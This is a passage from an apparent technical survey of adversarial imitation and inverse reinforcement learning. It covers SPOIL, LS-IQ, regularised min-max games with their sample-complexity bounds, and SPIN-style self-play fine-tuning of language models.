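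In the experiments, the expert's network was 64 units wide and the learner's was often narrower. OVI did better than cloning, than a value-based method that uses only recordings, and than DAgger, which queries the expert but copies its actions directly. Its lead was largest when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's. The gain depends on being able to query the expert during training, as is possible when a smaller model learns from a large language model.

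## SPOIL: a saddle point without access to the environment

OVI needs an expert who can answer questions during training, but often the learner has only a fixed set of recordings of the expert. An adversary that proposes rewards is then of little use, because its payoff $\langle w, d^{\pi^E}-d^{\pi}\rangle$ depends on the learner's visits $d^{\pi}$, which depend on where the learner's actions lead. The recordings show this only for actions the expert took.

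The game still works if the adversary proposes action-value functions instead. Write $Q^{\pi}_h(s,a)$ for the expected reward from step $h$ onwards when the learner takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$. Suppose the expert plays the first few steps of an episode and the learner finishes it. If the expert plays one more step, the total changes only by the difference in $Q^\pi$ between the expert's action and the learner's. Adding up these changes, one step at a time, gives the whole gap:

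$$V(\pi^E)-V(\pi)=\sum_h\sum_s d_h^{\pi^E}(s)\sum_a\big(\pi^E_h(a\mid s)-\pi_h(a\mid s)\big)\,Q_h^{\pi}(s,a).$$

This is the performance-difference identity. OVI uses the version with the learner's states and the expert's value function. Here the states are the expert's, so the learner can estimate the right side from recordings for any candidate $Q$. As in OVI, an adversary picks, from some class, the function that maximizes the right side. Because the learner runs no new episodes, it has to rely on the function class for the consequences of a wrong action.

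### Three kinds of adversary

*Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) sorts imitation methods by what the adversary may test. In the table, $\varepsilon$ is the highest average payoff per step that an adversary can still get, after rescaling all functions to the same size. The constant $c$ is the largest loss that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over afterwards.

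| The adversary proposes | It compares actions or visits in | The learner needs | Worst gap, up to constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards, as in GAIL | Both players' episodes | The environment | $\varepsilon H$ |
| Values of the learner's policy | The expert's states | Recordings only | $\varepsilon H^2$ |
| Values of the expert's policy | The learner's states | The environment and an expert to query | $\varepsilon cH$ |

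An example shows where the extra factor of $H$ comes from. Suppose an episode has 100 steps and one wrong move leads to a dead end. If the learner makes that move with probability 0.1 at the first step and never afterwards, the mismatch in the expert's states is 0.1 at one step in 100, or 0.001 on average, but the learner loses about 10 rewards in expectation. With a reward adversary, the mismatch also includes every later step the learner spends in the dead end, so the average is about 0.1. For that average to be 0.001, the learner can enter the dead end in only 0.1% of episodes, which reduces its expected total reward by about 0.1.

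*A unifying, game-theoretic framework for imitation learning* (Swamy, 2021), a plain-language account, summarises the bounds as growing quadratically with $H$ for offline methods and linearly for methods with a simulator or an expert to query. With expert queries, the growth is linear only if $c$ doesn't grow with $H$. On the cliff, even the expert can't undo a fall, so $c$ is of order $H$ and the upper bound is quadratic again.

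Swamy also concludes that access to the environment is necessary for learning good policies. The bounds don't establish this, because they hold $\varepsilon$ fixed while episodes get longer. More demonstrations can reduce $\varepsilon$, which is how cloning sometimes avoids quadratic growth.

The offline game avoids the exponential search that reward matching can require. When the set of expert states is fixed, a learner with 4 actions available at each of 10 steps makes only 10 separate choices.

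### AdVIL and AdRIL

Swamy and colleagues turned the offline game into an algorithm called AdVIL. Both players are neural networks and take gradient steps, but the adversary has the higher learning rate, so it stays close to a best response. On simulated robots, AdVIL matched cloning on most tasks. It also matched ValueDICE, an earlier offline adversarial method, with about a tenth of the computation. Cloning recovered the expert's performance on these tasks once it had enough data, so there was little room to beat it.

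Their method for reward adversaries, AdRIL, does use the environment. In a tabular problem, its reward after $k$ rounds is the expert's visit frequency minus the learner's average frequency over all earlier rounds. Online gradient descent produces the same reward up to scale, as long as the projection has no effect. In continuous tasks the learner rarely sees the same state twice, so AdRIL gives expert pairs a reward of +1 and old learner pairs a reward proportional to $-1/k$. It did better than GAIL in the tested environments and avoided the sudden collapse of SQIL, a similar method that never updates its reward.

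### One regularised update for both players

The next step towards SPOIL was to stop alternating between rewards and policies. Viano, Kamoutsi and colleagues (2022), in *Proximal Point Imitation Learning*, compute both in one regularised update. This is the PPIL method from the comparison of linear methods. In simplified form, each round solves

$$d^{(t+1)}=\arg\min_{d\in\mathcal D}\Big\{\max_{w\in\mathcal W}\langle w,\hat d^{E}-d\rangle+\frac1\eta B\big(d\,\|\,d^{(t)}\big)\Big\},$$

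where $B$ penalises moving far from the previous occupancy measure. A gradient method picks the worst reward for the *old* policy and then moves. Here the reward is the worst one for the *new* policy.

The one-state game with a 70–30 expert shows the difference. Suppose the learner starts at 50% and can move by at most 15 percentage points per round. The gradient method goes to 65%, then keeps alternating between 80% and 65%. The proximal update, with squared distance as the penalty, goes to 65%, then to exactly 70%, and stays there.

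To solve the update, Viano and colleagues treat the value function as a Lagrange multiplier on the constraints that tie visits to the dynamics. Each round reduces to maximising one concave function jointly over the reward weights and the value function. They then compute the policy with the same multiplicative update as in online apprenticeship learning.

With exact solutions, the mismatch shrinks like $1/T$, but estimating each update from samples makes the full guarantee much weaker.

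An offline variant, which needs no access to the environment, takes a single proximal step and penalises distance from the expert's feature frequencies instead of the previous round's. On the Atari game Pong, it reached the expert's level after about 200,000 recorded state-action pairs.

### SPOIL's two updates

Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025), in *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right*, drop the reward altogether. Their method, saddle-point offline imitation learning (SPOIL), plays the value-function game on recordings alone. The task has no fixed end and discounts later rewards by $\gamma$ per step, so $H$ again stands for $1/(1-\gamma)$. The data are $N$ state-action pairs $(s_i,a_i)$, drawn independently from the expert's discounted visits, which in practice means about one pair per trajectory. The estimated payoff is

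$$\hat L(\pi,Q)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(Q(s_i,a_i)-\sum_a\pi(a\mid s_i)\,Q(s_i,a)\Big).$$

SPOIL starts from the uniform policy. In each round, the adversary, or critic, plays a best response, and the policy player, or actor, takes a small multiplicative step:

$$Q^{(t)}\in\arg\max_{Q\in\mathcal Q}\hat L(\pi^{(t)},Q),\qquad \pi^{(t+1)}(a\mid s)\propto\pi^{(t)}(a\mid s)\,e^{\eta Q^{(t)}(s,a)} .$$

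After $T$ rounds it returns one of the policies at random.

Both updates require little computation when the value functions are linear in $d$ known features. The critic subtracts the average features of the learner's actions from those of the expert's actions in the same states, then sets its weight vector to the longest allowed vector in the direction of that difference. The actor stores only the sum of these weight vectors.

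In the one-state game, with values between 0 and 1 and $\eta=0.5$, the learner's share of action 1 goes from 50% to 62% to 73%, then back to 62%, and so on. Every policy after the first is close to the expert's 70%. By contrast, when the policy player best-responded and the adversary took small steps, only the average of the policies was good.

### Why this gives a guarantee

The proof has four steps.

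1. By the performance-difference identity, the gap of $\pi^{(t)}$ is $H$ times its true payoff against its own value function, $L(\pi^{(t)},Q^{\pi^{(t)}})$.
2. That value function belongs to the class $\mathcal Q$, so the critic's choice $Q^{(t)}$ has at least as high an estimated payoff. Replacing estimated payoffs with true ones costs at most $2\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the largest sampling error over the class.
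3. The payoff against $Q^{(t)}$ measures how far the expert's actions beat the learner's in the expert's states. Summed over rounds, it is the regret of multiplicative weights in each state, as in online apprenticeship learning. Because the states come from the recordings, the learner needs neither exploration nor a model. With the best step size, the average is at most $H\sqrt{2\ln A/T}$.
4. A bound on $\Delta$ that covers every value function in the class and every policy SPOIL might produce completes the proof.

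The last step separates linear classes from general ones. A sum of linear functions is linear, so $d$ numbers describe the actor's policy however many rounds it has played. In a general class, the policy may depend on all the earlier value functions separately. The logarithm of the number of possible policies then grows in proportion to $T$, which is itself of order $1/\varepsilon^2$. For a gap of $\varepsilon$ in total discounted reward, up to logarithms, the rates are

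$$N\gtrsim\frac{d}{(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2}\ \text{ (linear)},\qquad N\gtrsim\frac{\log\mathcal N(\mathcal Q)}{(1-\gamma)^8\varepsilon^4}\ \text{ (general)},$$

where $\mathcal N(\mathcal Q)$ is the covering number of the class.

For 20 states, 4 actions and $\gamma=0.9$, giving each state-action pair its own feature makes $d=80$. Reaching a gap of 1 then takes on the order of 800,000 demonstrations. A reward adversary with access to the environment needs about 8,000, because rewards are at most 1 while values can be as large as $H$. The general bound would multiply the log covering number by 100 million. Cloning needs about 2,500 demonstrations if the expert is deterministic and uses the same table at every step. SPOIL's theory therefore offers an advantage only when a few features describe the values of all policies and the expert's policy is complicated.

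### When the expert is harder to describe than the values

SPOIL doesn't need a policy class that contains the expert, and a one-state example by Moulin and colleagues shows why this can matter. Five actions have feature values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the reward is the feature times an unknown number. The expert usually picks −2 or 2, with equal probability. A standard softmax policy with a linear score can't copy this behaviour, because it must either favour one end or give every action the same probability.

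But the expert's average feature is 0, and so is the uniform policy's, which means they earn the same expected reward whatever the unknown number is. Every linear value function gives SPOIL's uniform starting policy a payoff of zero, so SPOIL has no error to correct.

SPOIL needs no access to the environment, but it assumes that the environment is one where the class contains the value function of *every* policy, not just the expert's. For example, suppose an episode has two steps. The expert goes right, which earns 1 whatever happens next. Going left earns 1 only if the learner then takes the correct one of two actions, and the expert knows which one is correct. Let the class contain two value functions, one for each possible correct action.

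Both functions value left and right equally at step one, because the expert would earn 1 on either side. The expert never goes left in the recordings, so both functions also have a payoff of zero, and the critic may keep choosing the wrong one. The learner then goes left half the time and takes the wrong action there. The learner's own value function would give left a lower value, which would expose the mistake, but that function isn't in the class. With OVI, asking the expert for one action in the left state would show which function is correct.

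This is an instance of a limit that *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* proves for every method that learns only from recordings. Such a method can need order $S/\varepsilon$ demonstrations, even when episodes have two steps, the expert is optimal, and the expert's values belong to a class of just two functions.

The stronger assumption holds if rewards and transition probabilities are linear in the features. The value of an action is its reward plus the average value of the next state, and that average is linear in the features whatever policy the agent follows afterwards. The assumption can also hold in environments with nonlinear dynamics.

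There is no practical way to check this assumption for a neural network. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* describes it as a restriction on the dynamics that a more expressive class can't simply remove. A larger class also lets the actor produce new policies, whose values must also be in the class. A full table always satisfies the assumption, but it sets $d=SA$, which removes the advantage of a short feature list. Moulin and colleagues would like to require accurate values only for the expert's policy, or only in the states the expert visits, but they are not optimistic about either.

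### Experiments against cloning and IQ-Learn

The main practical alternative to SPOIL is *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021). *IQ-Learn* adds an entropy bonus, so the best policy for any fixed $Q$ chooses actions with probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$. Substituting this policy into the payoff removes the policy player and leaves one concave maximisation over $Q$. From a single recorded trajectory, IQ-Learn matched the expert on Acrobot (swinging up a two-link pendulum) and came close on CartPole (balancing a pole).

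Without the entropy bonus and a penalty on rewards, IQ-Learn and SPOIL have the same payoff, but IQ-Learn searches for the best value function and SPOIL for the best policy. Moulin and colleagues prefer to search for the policy because the payoff then bounds the learner's gap directly. A nearly optimal adversary does not necessarily identify a good policy, as the saddle-point reward of zero showed in the original game.

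The first experiment used a random environment with 500 states, 1,000 actions and only 7 features. One expert was a simple softmax policy, and the other was a three-layer network trained to resemble it. SPOIL did well with both. Cloning did poorly with the second, even though its policy class contained that expert. But the two experts behaved similarly, so cloning with a simple policy class might have worked on the second too. The result therefore reflects the drawback of giving cloning a large policy class more than the difficulty of imitating a truly complicated expert.

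On CartPole, Acrobot and LunarLander, with ten runs each, SPOIL performed about as well as IQ-Learn and better than behavioral cloning and PPIL. The comparison used the best policy each method found during training, but a learner without rewards couldn't tell which policy was best. The neural version replaced the critic's best response, which the proof relies on, with one gradient step.

The OVI experiments included SPOIL as the value-based method that learns only from recordings. As the learner's network shrank, SPOIL's performance generally fell faster than OVI's, most clearly on CartPole and Acrobot. This fits the theory, since a small network is more likely to represent one expert's values than the values of every policy. But OVI also had the expert's answers in states the learner visited, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the assumption about which values the network can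 represent.

### What the recordings leave out

Without interaction, SPOIL also loses the advantage that matching had over cloning in the three-state example. SPOIL's payoff contains no term for $s^2$ at step one, so if every state and action has a separate value, nothing favours the expert's action there. SPOIL can learn the expert's action in such a state only through features that the state shares with recorded ones.

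Dropping the reward also has a drawback, since a learned reward can sometimes be reused when the dynamics change. Viano and colleagues trained PPIL in a grid world and then swapped the effects of the movement actions. The imitating policy failed in the new grid, while a policy planned from the learned reward was optimal. They don't expect this to work in general, but it isn't an option with SPOIL, which learns no reward. SPOIL's value functions depend on the old dynamics, so they are out of date once the dynamics change.

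## Regularised games and faster rates

Some methods, unlike SPOIL, keep the reward and add penalties that make the payoff curved instead of linear. The adversary's total regret can then grow as slowly as $\ln T$ rather than $\sqrt T$.

### Why curvature helps

A loss $f_t$ is $\alpha$-strongly convex if it rises above each of its tangents at least as fast as a quadratic:

$$f_t(u)\ \ge\ f_t(w)+\langle g,u-w\rangle+\frac{\alpha}{2}\|u-w\|^2 ,$$

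where $g$ is the gradient at $w$. The proof for linear losses had no quadratic term. With it, the adversary's extra loss compared with a fixed reward $u$ is at most $\langle g^{(t)},w^{(t)}-u\rangle-\frac{\alpha}{2}\|w^{(t)}-u\|^2$. The old bound on the inner product still holds, and with the shrinking step size $\eta_t=1/(\alpha t)$ it gives

$$f_t(w^{(t)})-f_t(u)\ \le\ \frac{\alpha}{2}\Big((t-1)\|w^{(t)}-u\|^2-t\,\|w^{(t+1)}-u\|^2\Big)+\frac{\|g^{(t)}\|^2}{2\alpha t}.$$

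Adding up the rounds works as before, except that the first distance now has a coefficient of zero, so only the gradients remain. If no gradient is longer than $G$,

$$R_T\ \le\ \frac{G^2}{2\alpha}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac1t\ \le\ \frac{G^2}{2\alpha}(1+\ln T).$$

Smaller steps give later distances more weight in the sum, and the quadratic term exactly cancels that increase. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) proves this bound. According to *Logarithmic Regret for Online Gradient Descent Beyond Strong Convexity* (2018), no algorithm can achieve a bound of better order for strongly convex losses.

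To use this in the imitation game, subtract $\frac{\alpha}{2}\|w\|^2$ from the payoff, with $\alpha\ge1$. Starting from zero, the adversary's reward becomes

$$w^{(t+1)}=\frac1\alpha\Big(\hat d^{E}-\frac1t\sum_{s=1}^{t}d^{(s)}\Big),$$

which has the same form as the reward in Abbeel and Ng's projection method. After the first round, the gradient is the difference between the latest occupancy measure and the average of the earlier ones, so $G^2\le2H$. The penalised payoff is still linear in $d$ and concave in $w$, so the earlier argument bounds its duality gap:

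$$\text{duality gap}\ \le\ \frac{H(1+\ln T)}{\alpha T}+\varepsilon_{\mathrm{RL}} .$$

With $\alpha=1$ and exact planning, the gap for the task with 10 steps, 20 states and 4 actions is below 1 after 49 rounds, whereas the linear game needed 16,000 rounds.

The two gaps measure different things, though. Against the penalised adversary, a policy's worst payoff is $\|\bar d-\hat d^{E}\|^2/(2\alpha)$, a *squared* Euclidean distance. Suppose some policy matches the recordings exactly. Then the bound gives $\|\bar d-\hat d^{E}\|^2\le2H(1+\ln T)/T$, and converting to the L1 distance that controls the imitation gap gives

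$$\sum_h\|\bar d_h-\hat d^{E}_h\|_1\ \le\ H\sqrt{\frac{2SA\,(1+\ln T)}{T}} .$$

This is the bound for linear losses multiplied by $\sqrt{1+\ln T}$. Getting the L1 distance below 1 now takes about 212,000 rounds, so by this measure the penalty makes the guarantee slightly worse. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) removes the logarithm in a related stochastic problem by averaging with unequal weights, but the square root would remain.

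### Penalising rewards where the players go

A plain squared penalty charges the same for a reward on every state-action pair. Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023), in *LS-IQ*, analyse one that charges according to how often the expert and the learner visit the pair:

$$\psi_\pi(w)=\frac{\alpha}{2}\sum_h\Big(\omega\,\mathbb E_{\pi^E}[w_h^2]+(1-\omega)\,\mathbb E_{\pi}[w_h^2]\Big).$$

LS-IQ weights the two equally, so $\omega=½$. For a pair that the expert visits with probability $q$ and the learner with probability $p$, the adversary's best reward is then

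$$w=\frac2\alpha\cdot\frac{q-p}{q+p},$$

which always lies between $-2/\alpha$ and $2/\alpha$. In the one-state game with a 70–30 expert, a 50–50 learner and $\alpha=2$, the rewards are 0.17 and −0.25.

IQ-Learn was originally derived with a penalty on rewards only for the expert's visits. The best reward is then $(q-p)/(\alpha q)$, which can become arbitrarily negative on pairs the expert rarely visits. This version was unstable on continuous control tasks, so the IQ-Learn code penalised rewards on both players' visits. Al-Hafez and colleagues showed that the learner then minimises a bounded $\chi^2$ divergence between the expert's visits and an equal mixture of both players' visits. Fitting the reward also becomes a least-squares problem, with a target of $2/\alpha$ on the expert's pairs and $-2/\alpha$ on the learner's.

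Because the penalty depends on where the learner goes, it also changes the policy player's problem. The adversary pays for large rewards on pairs the learner visits, so the policy player should maximise a shaped reward:

$$\tilde w_h(s,a)=w_h(s,a)+\frac{\alpha(1-\omega)}{2}\,w_h(s,a)^2 .$$

IQ-Learn left out the squared term. LS-IQ can include it by learning a second value function for it.

### Dually Regularized AIL

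The algorithm in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, Dually Regularized AIL, combines this reward penalty with a penalty on the policy. Let $D(\pi)$ be the expected total over an episode of $\log\big(\pi_h(a\mid s)/\pi^{\mathrm{ref}}_h(a\mid s)\big)$, a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a known reference policy. The payoff is

$$L(\pi,w)=\big(V^w(\pi^E)-\tau D(\pi^E)\big)-\big(V^w(\pi)-\tau D(\pi)\big)-\psi_\pi(w).$$

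If the reference chooses actions uniformly, the KL penalty is an entropy bonus like the one in GAIL, apart from a constant. The reference can also be a cloned policy. Each episode has four steps:

1. Working backwards from the last step, the learner fits a value function to all stored transitions by least squares, using the current shaped reward. It adds a bonus for unfamiliar pairs to get an optimistic estimate $\hat Q$.
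2. It sets its policy to $\pi_h(a\mid s)\propto\pi^{\mathrm{ref}}_h(a\mid s)\,e^{\hat Q_h(s,a)/\tau}$.
3. It runs this policy for one episode.
4. The adversary estimates its gradient $\hat g_k$ from the demonstrations and the new episode, and takes a mirror-descent step over a convex reward class $\mathcal R$:

$$w^{(k+1)}=\arg\min_{w\in\mathcal R}\Big\{\langle\hat g_k,w\rangle+\frac{\alpha}{4}\sum_h\|w_h-w^{(k)}_h\|_{k,h}^2\Big\}.$$

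The policy in the second step is the exact optimum for the estimated values. With a uniform reference and two actions whose values differ by 0.4, the better action has a probability of 69% at $\tau=0.5$ and 99.97% at $\tau=0.05$.

The distance in the fourth step weights each pair by the visits so far:

$$\|v\|_{k,h}^2=k\,\omega\,\hat{\mathbb E}_{\pi^E}[v^2]+(1-\omega)\sum_{j=1}^{k}v\big(s_h^{(j)},a_h^{(j)}\big)^2,$$

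where $\hat{\mathbb E}_{\pi^E}$ averages over the demonstrations. The step size $1/(\alpha t)$ would not work here, because a pair that neither player visits carries no penalty and its loss has no curvature. With the weighted distance, the reward moves slowly on pairs with many visits and can still move far on new ones. *A Survey of Algorithms and Analysis for Adaptive Online Learning* (2014) uses the same idea in a simpler form, in which the shrinking step size for strongly convex losses comes from a distance that grows with $t$.

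### What each penalty contributes

After $K$ episodes with $N$ demonstrations, the algorithm returns the mixture of all its policies. For fixed penalties, the duality gap of $L$ is of order $1/K+1/N$, even if the expert randomises. The table gives the terms for $\omega=½$ and $\alpha\le1$, omitting constants and logarithms. $L_R$ is, as before, the log covering number of the reward class, and $L_Q$ is that of the value functions and their bonuses. $d_R$ and $d_Q$ are versions of the eluder dimension.

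| Source of error | Contribution to the gap | Penalty behind the fast rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reward updates based on one episode per policy | $H(d_R+L_R)/(\alpha K)$ | Squared rewards |
| Too few demonstrations | $HL_R/(\alpha N)$ | Squared rewards |
| Exploration and value estimation | $H^5d_QL_Q/(\tau K)$ | KL divergence |

The demonstration term shows how a penalty can reduce sampling error. Suppose the adversary's reward differs from a rival reward by a mean square of $m$ on the expert's visits. The demonstrations misjudge the expert's lead under one reward relative to the other by about $\sqrt{m/N}$. The proof uses half the curvature to keep the updates stable, and the other half subtracts $\alpha m/8$ here. Whatever $m$ is,

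$$\sqrt{\frac mN}-\frac{\alpha m}{8}\ \le\ \frac{2}{\alpha N}.$$

The curvature outweighs the noise when two rewards are far apart, and there is little noise when they are close. The adversary reuses the same demonstrations in every round, so its rewards depend on the chance features of that sample. The proof therefore bounds the error for all pairs of rewards at once.

The analysis of the KL term uses an argument from *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025). A greedy policy can lose up to $e$ when a value estimate is too high by $e$. With the KL penalty, the policy changes gradually with the estimate, and the regularised loss is at most $e^2/(2\tau)$. For $e=0.1$ and $\tau=0.5$, that is 0.01 instead of 0.1. After $n$ visits to a state-action pair, the error is of order $1/\sqrt n$ and its square is of order $1/n$, so the squares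 add up to order $\log K$ over $K$ episodes. But at $\tau=0.01$ the bound for $e=0.1$ is 0.5, so the quadratic bound is useful only once the error is small compared with $\tau$.

The guarantee also requires the value class to be complete, as OPT-AIL's does, now for every shaped reward.

### Fast rates for inverse reinforcement learning

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, get a $1/N$ rate without penalising the reward. They keep only an entropy bonus of strength $\tau$ and look for the reward that minimises

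$$\hat L(w)=\max_\pi\big\{V^w(\pi)+\tau\mathcal H(\pi)\big\}-\langle w,\hat d^{E}\rangle .$$

Without the entropy term, this loss can have flat pieces and corners where the best policy switches. With entropy, the best policy shifts gradually as the reward changes, which makes the loss curved. In the one-state game with a reward of $\theta$ on action 1 and 0 on action 2, the loss is $\tau\ln(1+e^{\theta/\tau})-0.7\,\theta$. This is the loss of logistic regression, and at its minimum the policy takes action 1 70% of the time.

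With unlimited data, minimising this loss is equivalent to supervised learning over the policies that are optimal for some reward in the class, choosing the one that makes the expert's actions most likely. The equivalence also holds for finite samples if the dynamics are deterministic. If they are random, the min-max loss is still convex, but the likelihood problem generally isn't.

For rewards that are linear in $k$ features, an error in the demonstrations only adds a linear term to the loss. The slope $\Delta$ of this term is the error in the expert's average feature totals, which is of order $1/\sqrt N$. Adding the term to a quadratic with curvature $\lambda$ moves its minimum by $\Delta/\lambda$. The true loss at the new minimum is higher by $\Delta^2/(2\lambda)$, which is of order $1/N$. The proof makes this precise by showing that the curvature changes little near the minimum.

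The result bounds the KL divergence between the expert's distribution over whole episodes and the learner's. If the dynamics are deterministic and the expert is optimal for some reward in the class, this divergence is of order $k/N$. Random dynamics can increase the constant, and an expert outside the class adds the divergence of the best policy in it. The theorem doesn't require the expert to cover all states, but it does assume that:

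- the features are known and bounded;
- no two feature weightings produce the same behaviour;
- $N$ is above a threshold that depends on $\tau$ and the curvature;
- the learner minimises the loss exactly, which requires planning in the environment.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour reduce the last task to no-regret learning. As in online apprenticeship learning, they add the two players' regrets, and the averaged reward $\bar w$ satisfies

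$$\hat L(\bar w)-\min_w\hat L(w)\ \le\ \frac{R^{w}_K+R^{\pi}_K}{K}.$$

Planning for the averaged reward is useful in the regularised game, unlike in the unregularised one, because entropy makes the best response unique. But the adversary's losses are still linear, so projected online gradient descent has regret of order $\sqrt K$, as do the known policy methods. The optimisation error therefore shrinks like $1/\sqrt K$, and matching a statistical error of order $1/N$ takes on the order of $N^2$ rounds, or about a million with 1,000 demonstrations.

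### From the regularised gap to the ordinary one

A $1/N$ rate in KL divergence is consistent with the $1/\sqrt N$ lower bound on the imitation gap that Foster and colleagues proved for experts that randomise, as the one-state game shows. With $N$ demonstrations of the 70–30 expert, the learner copies the recorded frequency of action 1, which is typically off by $\sqrt{0.21/N}$. If only action 1 earns a reward, the learner's expected reward differs from the expert's by the same amount.

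| Demonstrations | Typical difference in reward | Expected KL divergence, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.046 | 0.005 |
| 10,000 | 0.0046 | 0.00005 |

A hundred times more data reduces the KL divergence by a factor of 100 and the difference in reward by a factor of 10, for the same policy.

Dually Regularized AIL also has a bias that more data can't remove. In the one-state game with exact expert data, a uniform reference, $\alpha=2$ and $\omega=½$, the learner at the saddle point of $L$ takes action 1 about 60% of the time for $\tau=0.5$ and 68% for $\tau=0.05$, compared with the expert's 70%. If only action 1 earns a reward, the imitation gap is 0.10 for $\tau=0.5$ and 0.02 for $\tau=0.05$, while the regularised gap is exactly zero.

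To bound the ordinary gap, put the true reward into $L$. The regularised gap bounds the payoff of the returned mixture $\bar\pi$, because the expert's own policy has a payoff of at most zero against every reward. Removing the penalties then adds at most $\tau D(\pi^E)+\alpha H/2$, since squared rewards are at most 1:

$$V(\pi^E)-V(\bar\pi)\ \le\ \text{regularised gap}+\tau D(\pi^E)+\frac{\alpha H}{2}.$$

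With $\alpha=1$, the last term alone is 5 out of a possible 10 in the running example, so both penalties have to shrink as the data grow. But shrinking them makes the fast terms larger, because $\alpha$ and $\tau$ are in the denominators. For the demonstrations, the sum to minimise is $\alpha H/2+HL_R/(\alpha N)$. The best $\alpha$ is of order $\sqrt{L_R/N}$, which makes the sum of order $H\sqrt{L_R/N}$, the same as for OPT-AIL. If the reward class is treated as a table with $L_R=SA=80$, a regularised gap of 0.1 at $\alpha=1$ requires on the order of 8,000 demonstrations, compared with 800,000 for an ordinary gap of 0.1.

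The same happens with the KL penalty. For a uniform reference, $D(\pi^E)$ can be as large as $H\ln A$, so the best $\tau$ and the policy player's part of the gap are both of order $1/\sqrt K$. In the tabular case, this bound requires on the order of $H^6S^2A^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, $H$ times as many as OPT-AIL's bound. A reference close to the expert would reduce the bias without a smaller $\tau$, but $D(\pi^E)$ is infinite if a cloned reference gives zero probability to an action the expert sometimes takes.

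These calculations combine upper bounds, so they don't rule out a better analysis. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also proves lower bounds for the simplest case, with one state and one step. The learner picks one of $A$ actions in each of $K$ rounds and sees a noisy reward. Up to logarithms, the best possible regularised regret is of order $A/\tau$ when $\tau$ is above $\sqrt{A/K}$ and $\sqrt{AK}$ when it is below, so the fast rate disappears as the penalty becomes weak. With 4 actions and 10,000 rounds, the change comes at $\tau=0.02$, where both expressions equal 200. At $\tau=0.5$, $A/\tau$ is only 8.

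For the entropy bonus, when the true reward is in the class, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour bound the ordinary gap directly by $\tau$ times the range of the entropy plus twice the sampling error of the expert's value. The range is 13.9 in the running example, so keeping the first term, the bias, below 0.1 requires $\tau$ below 0.0072. They note that shrinking $\tau$ like $1/\sqrt N$ preserves the usual square-root rate and that setting it to zero removes the bias, so entropy does not improve this guarantee. The benefit comes from planning with the dynamics. They cite continuous control tasks where cloning errors can grow exponentially with episode length, while their bound depends only on how well the demonstrations estimate values for rewards in the class.

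### What the experiments cover

*Provable Benefits of Regularization* reports no experiments, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour say that empirical work is still needed. The closest evidence comes from LS-IQ, which has experiments but no convergence rates. Al-Hafez and colleagues tested it on five standard simulated robots and a model of the Atlas humanoid, with 1 to 25 demonstrations and five runs per setting. LS-IQ matched or outperformed GAIL, IQ-Learn and SQIL.

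Part of the improvement may come from how LS-IQ handles the end of an episode. IQ-Learn gives a terminal state a value of zero, which can make ending an episode early look too attractive. In a small navigation task where entering a forbidden area ended the episode, IQ-Learn did not reach the goal consistently, while the version with corrected terminal values did.

The experiments also tested the second value function, which makes the policy update consistent with the penalty on the learner's visits, but it had little effect. Replacing the learned value targets on expert data with a constant, the highest value the penalty allows, improved results much more. Al-Hafez and colleagues justify this change only by intuition, and Dually Regularized AIL does not use it.

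## Self-play fine-tuning of language models as an imitation game

The reward penalty from LS-IQ has also been used to train language models, where demonstrations are plentiful. Developers usually teach a pretrained model to answer requests by supervised fine-tuning, in which they collect prompts with good answers and train the model to make those answers likely. This is behavioural cloning, where a prompt $x$ is the state, a whole response $y$ is the action, the model is the policy $\pi(y\mid x)$, and the fine-tuning data are the demonstrations of an expert $\pi^E$.

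### Learning to prefer the reference answers

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, get more out of the same data with a method called SPIN. Each round has three steps:

1. The current model $\pi^{(t)}$ writes its own answer $y'$ to every prompt.
2. A copy $\pi$ of the model trains on pairs of a reference answer $y$ and the model's answer $y'$, to minimise
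$$\mathbb E\,\log\!\big(1+e^{-(w(x,y)-w(x,y'))}\big),\qquad w(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi^{(t)}(y\mid x)}.$$
3. The trained copy becomes $\pi^{(t+1)}$.

SPIN has no separate reward network. The implicit reward $w$ is positive when the new model makes a response more likely than the old one did. This works because of the form of the policy player's reply. If the policy player maximises expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the previous model, the solution is

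$$\pi^{(t+1)}(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi^{(t)}(y\mid x)\,e^{w(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Solving for $w$ gives the log-ratio above, up to a constant for each prompt. Training the log-ratio to separate the two kinds of answers therefore trains the adversary, and the resulting network is already the policy player's reply.

With unlimited data and an exact minimum, Chen and colleagues prove that

$$\pi^{(t+1)}\ \propto\ \pi^{(t)}\,\big(\pi^E/\pi^{(t)}\big)^{1/\beta}.$$

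In the one-state game with a 70–30 expert, a learner that starts at 50% reaches 70% in one round if $\beta=1$. With $\beta=2$ it goes to 60%, then 65%, and keeps approaching 70%. With $\beta=½$ it overshoots to 84%, returns to 50%, and alternates between the two forever.

Chen and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned on UltraChat, a set of dialogues generated by OpenAI models. Four rounds of self-play on 50,000 UltraChat prompts raised the model's average score on six benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16. Further epochs of ordinary fine-tuning added little.

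SPIN was less stable in later experiments by Wang, Chen and colleagues (*SPACE*, 2025), where its average score peaked in the second round and then fell. They point out that when the model's answer is identical to the reference, the two log-ratios cancel and the pair provides no training signal. This explains less than it seems to, because two matching distributions still produce different individual answers. SPIN's logistic loss then still favours leaving the model unchanged, and only a linear loss becomes completely flat. Their remedy, SPACE, classifies each answer separately as real or generated, so each has its own target.

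### The min-max objective and the theorem

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, identify these methods with the imitation game. Their objective, in its linear form, is

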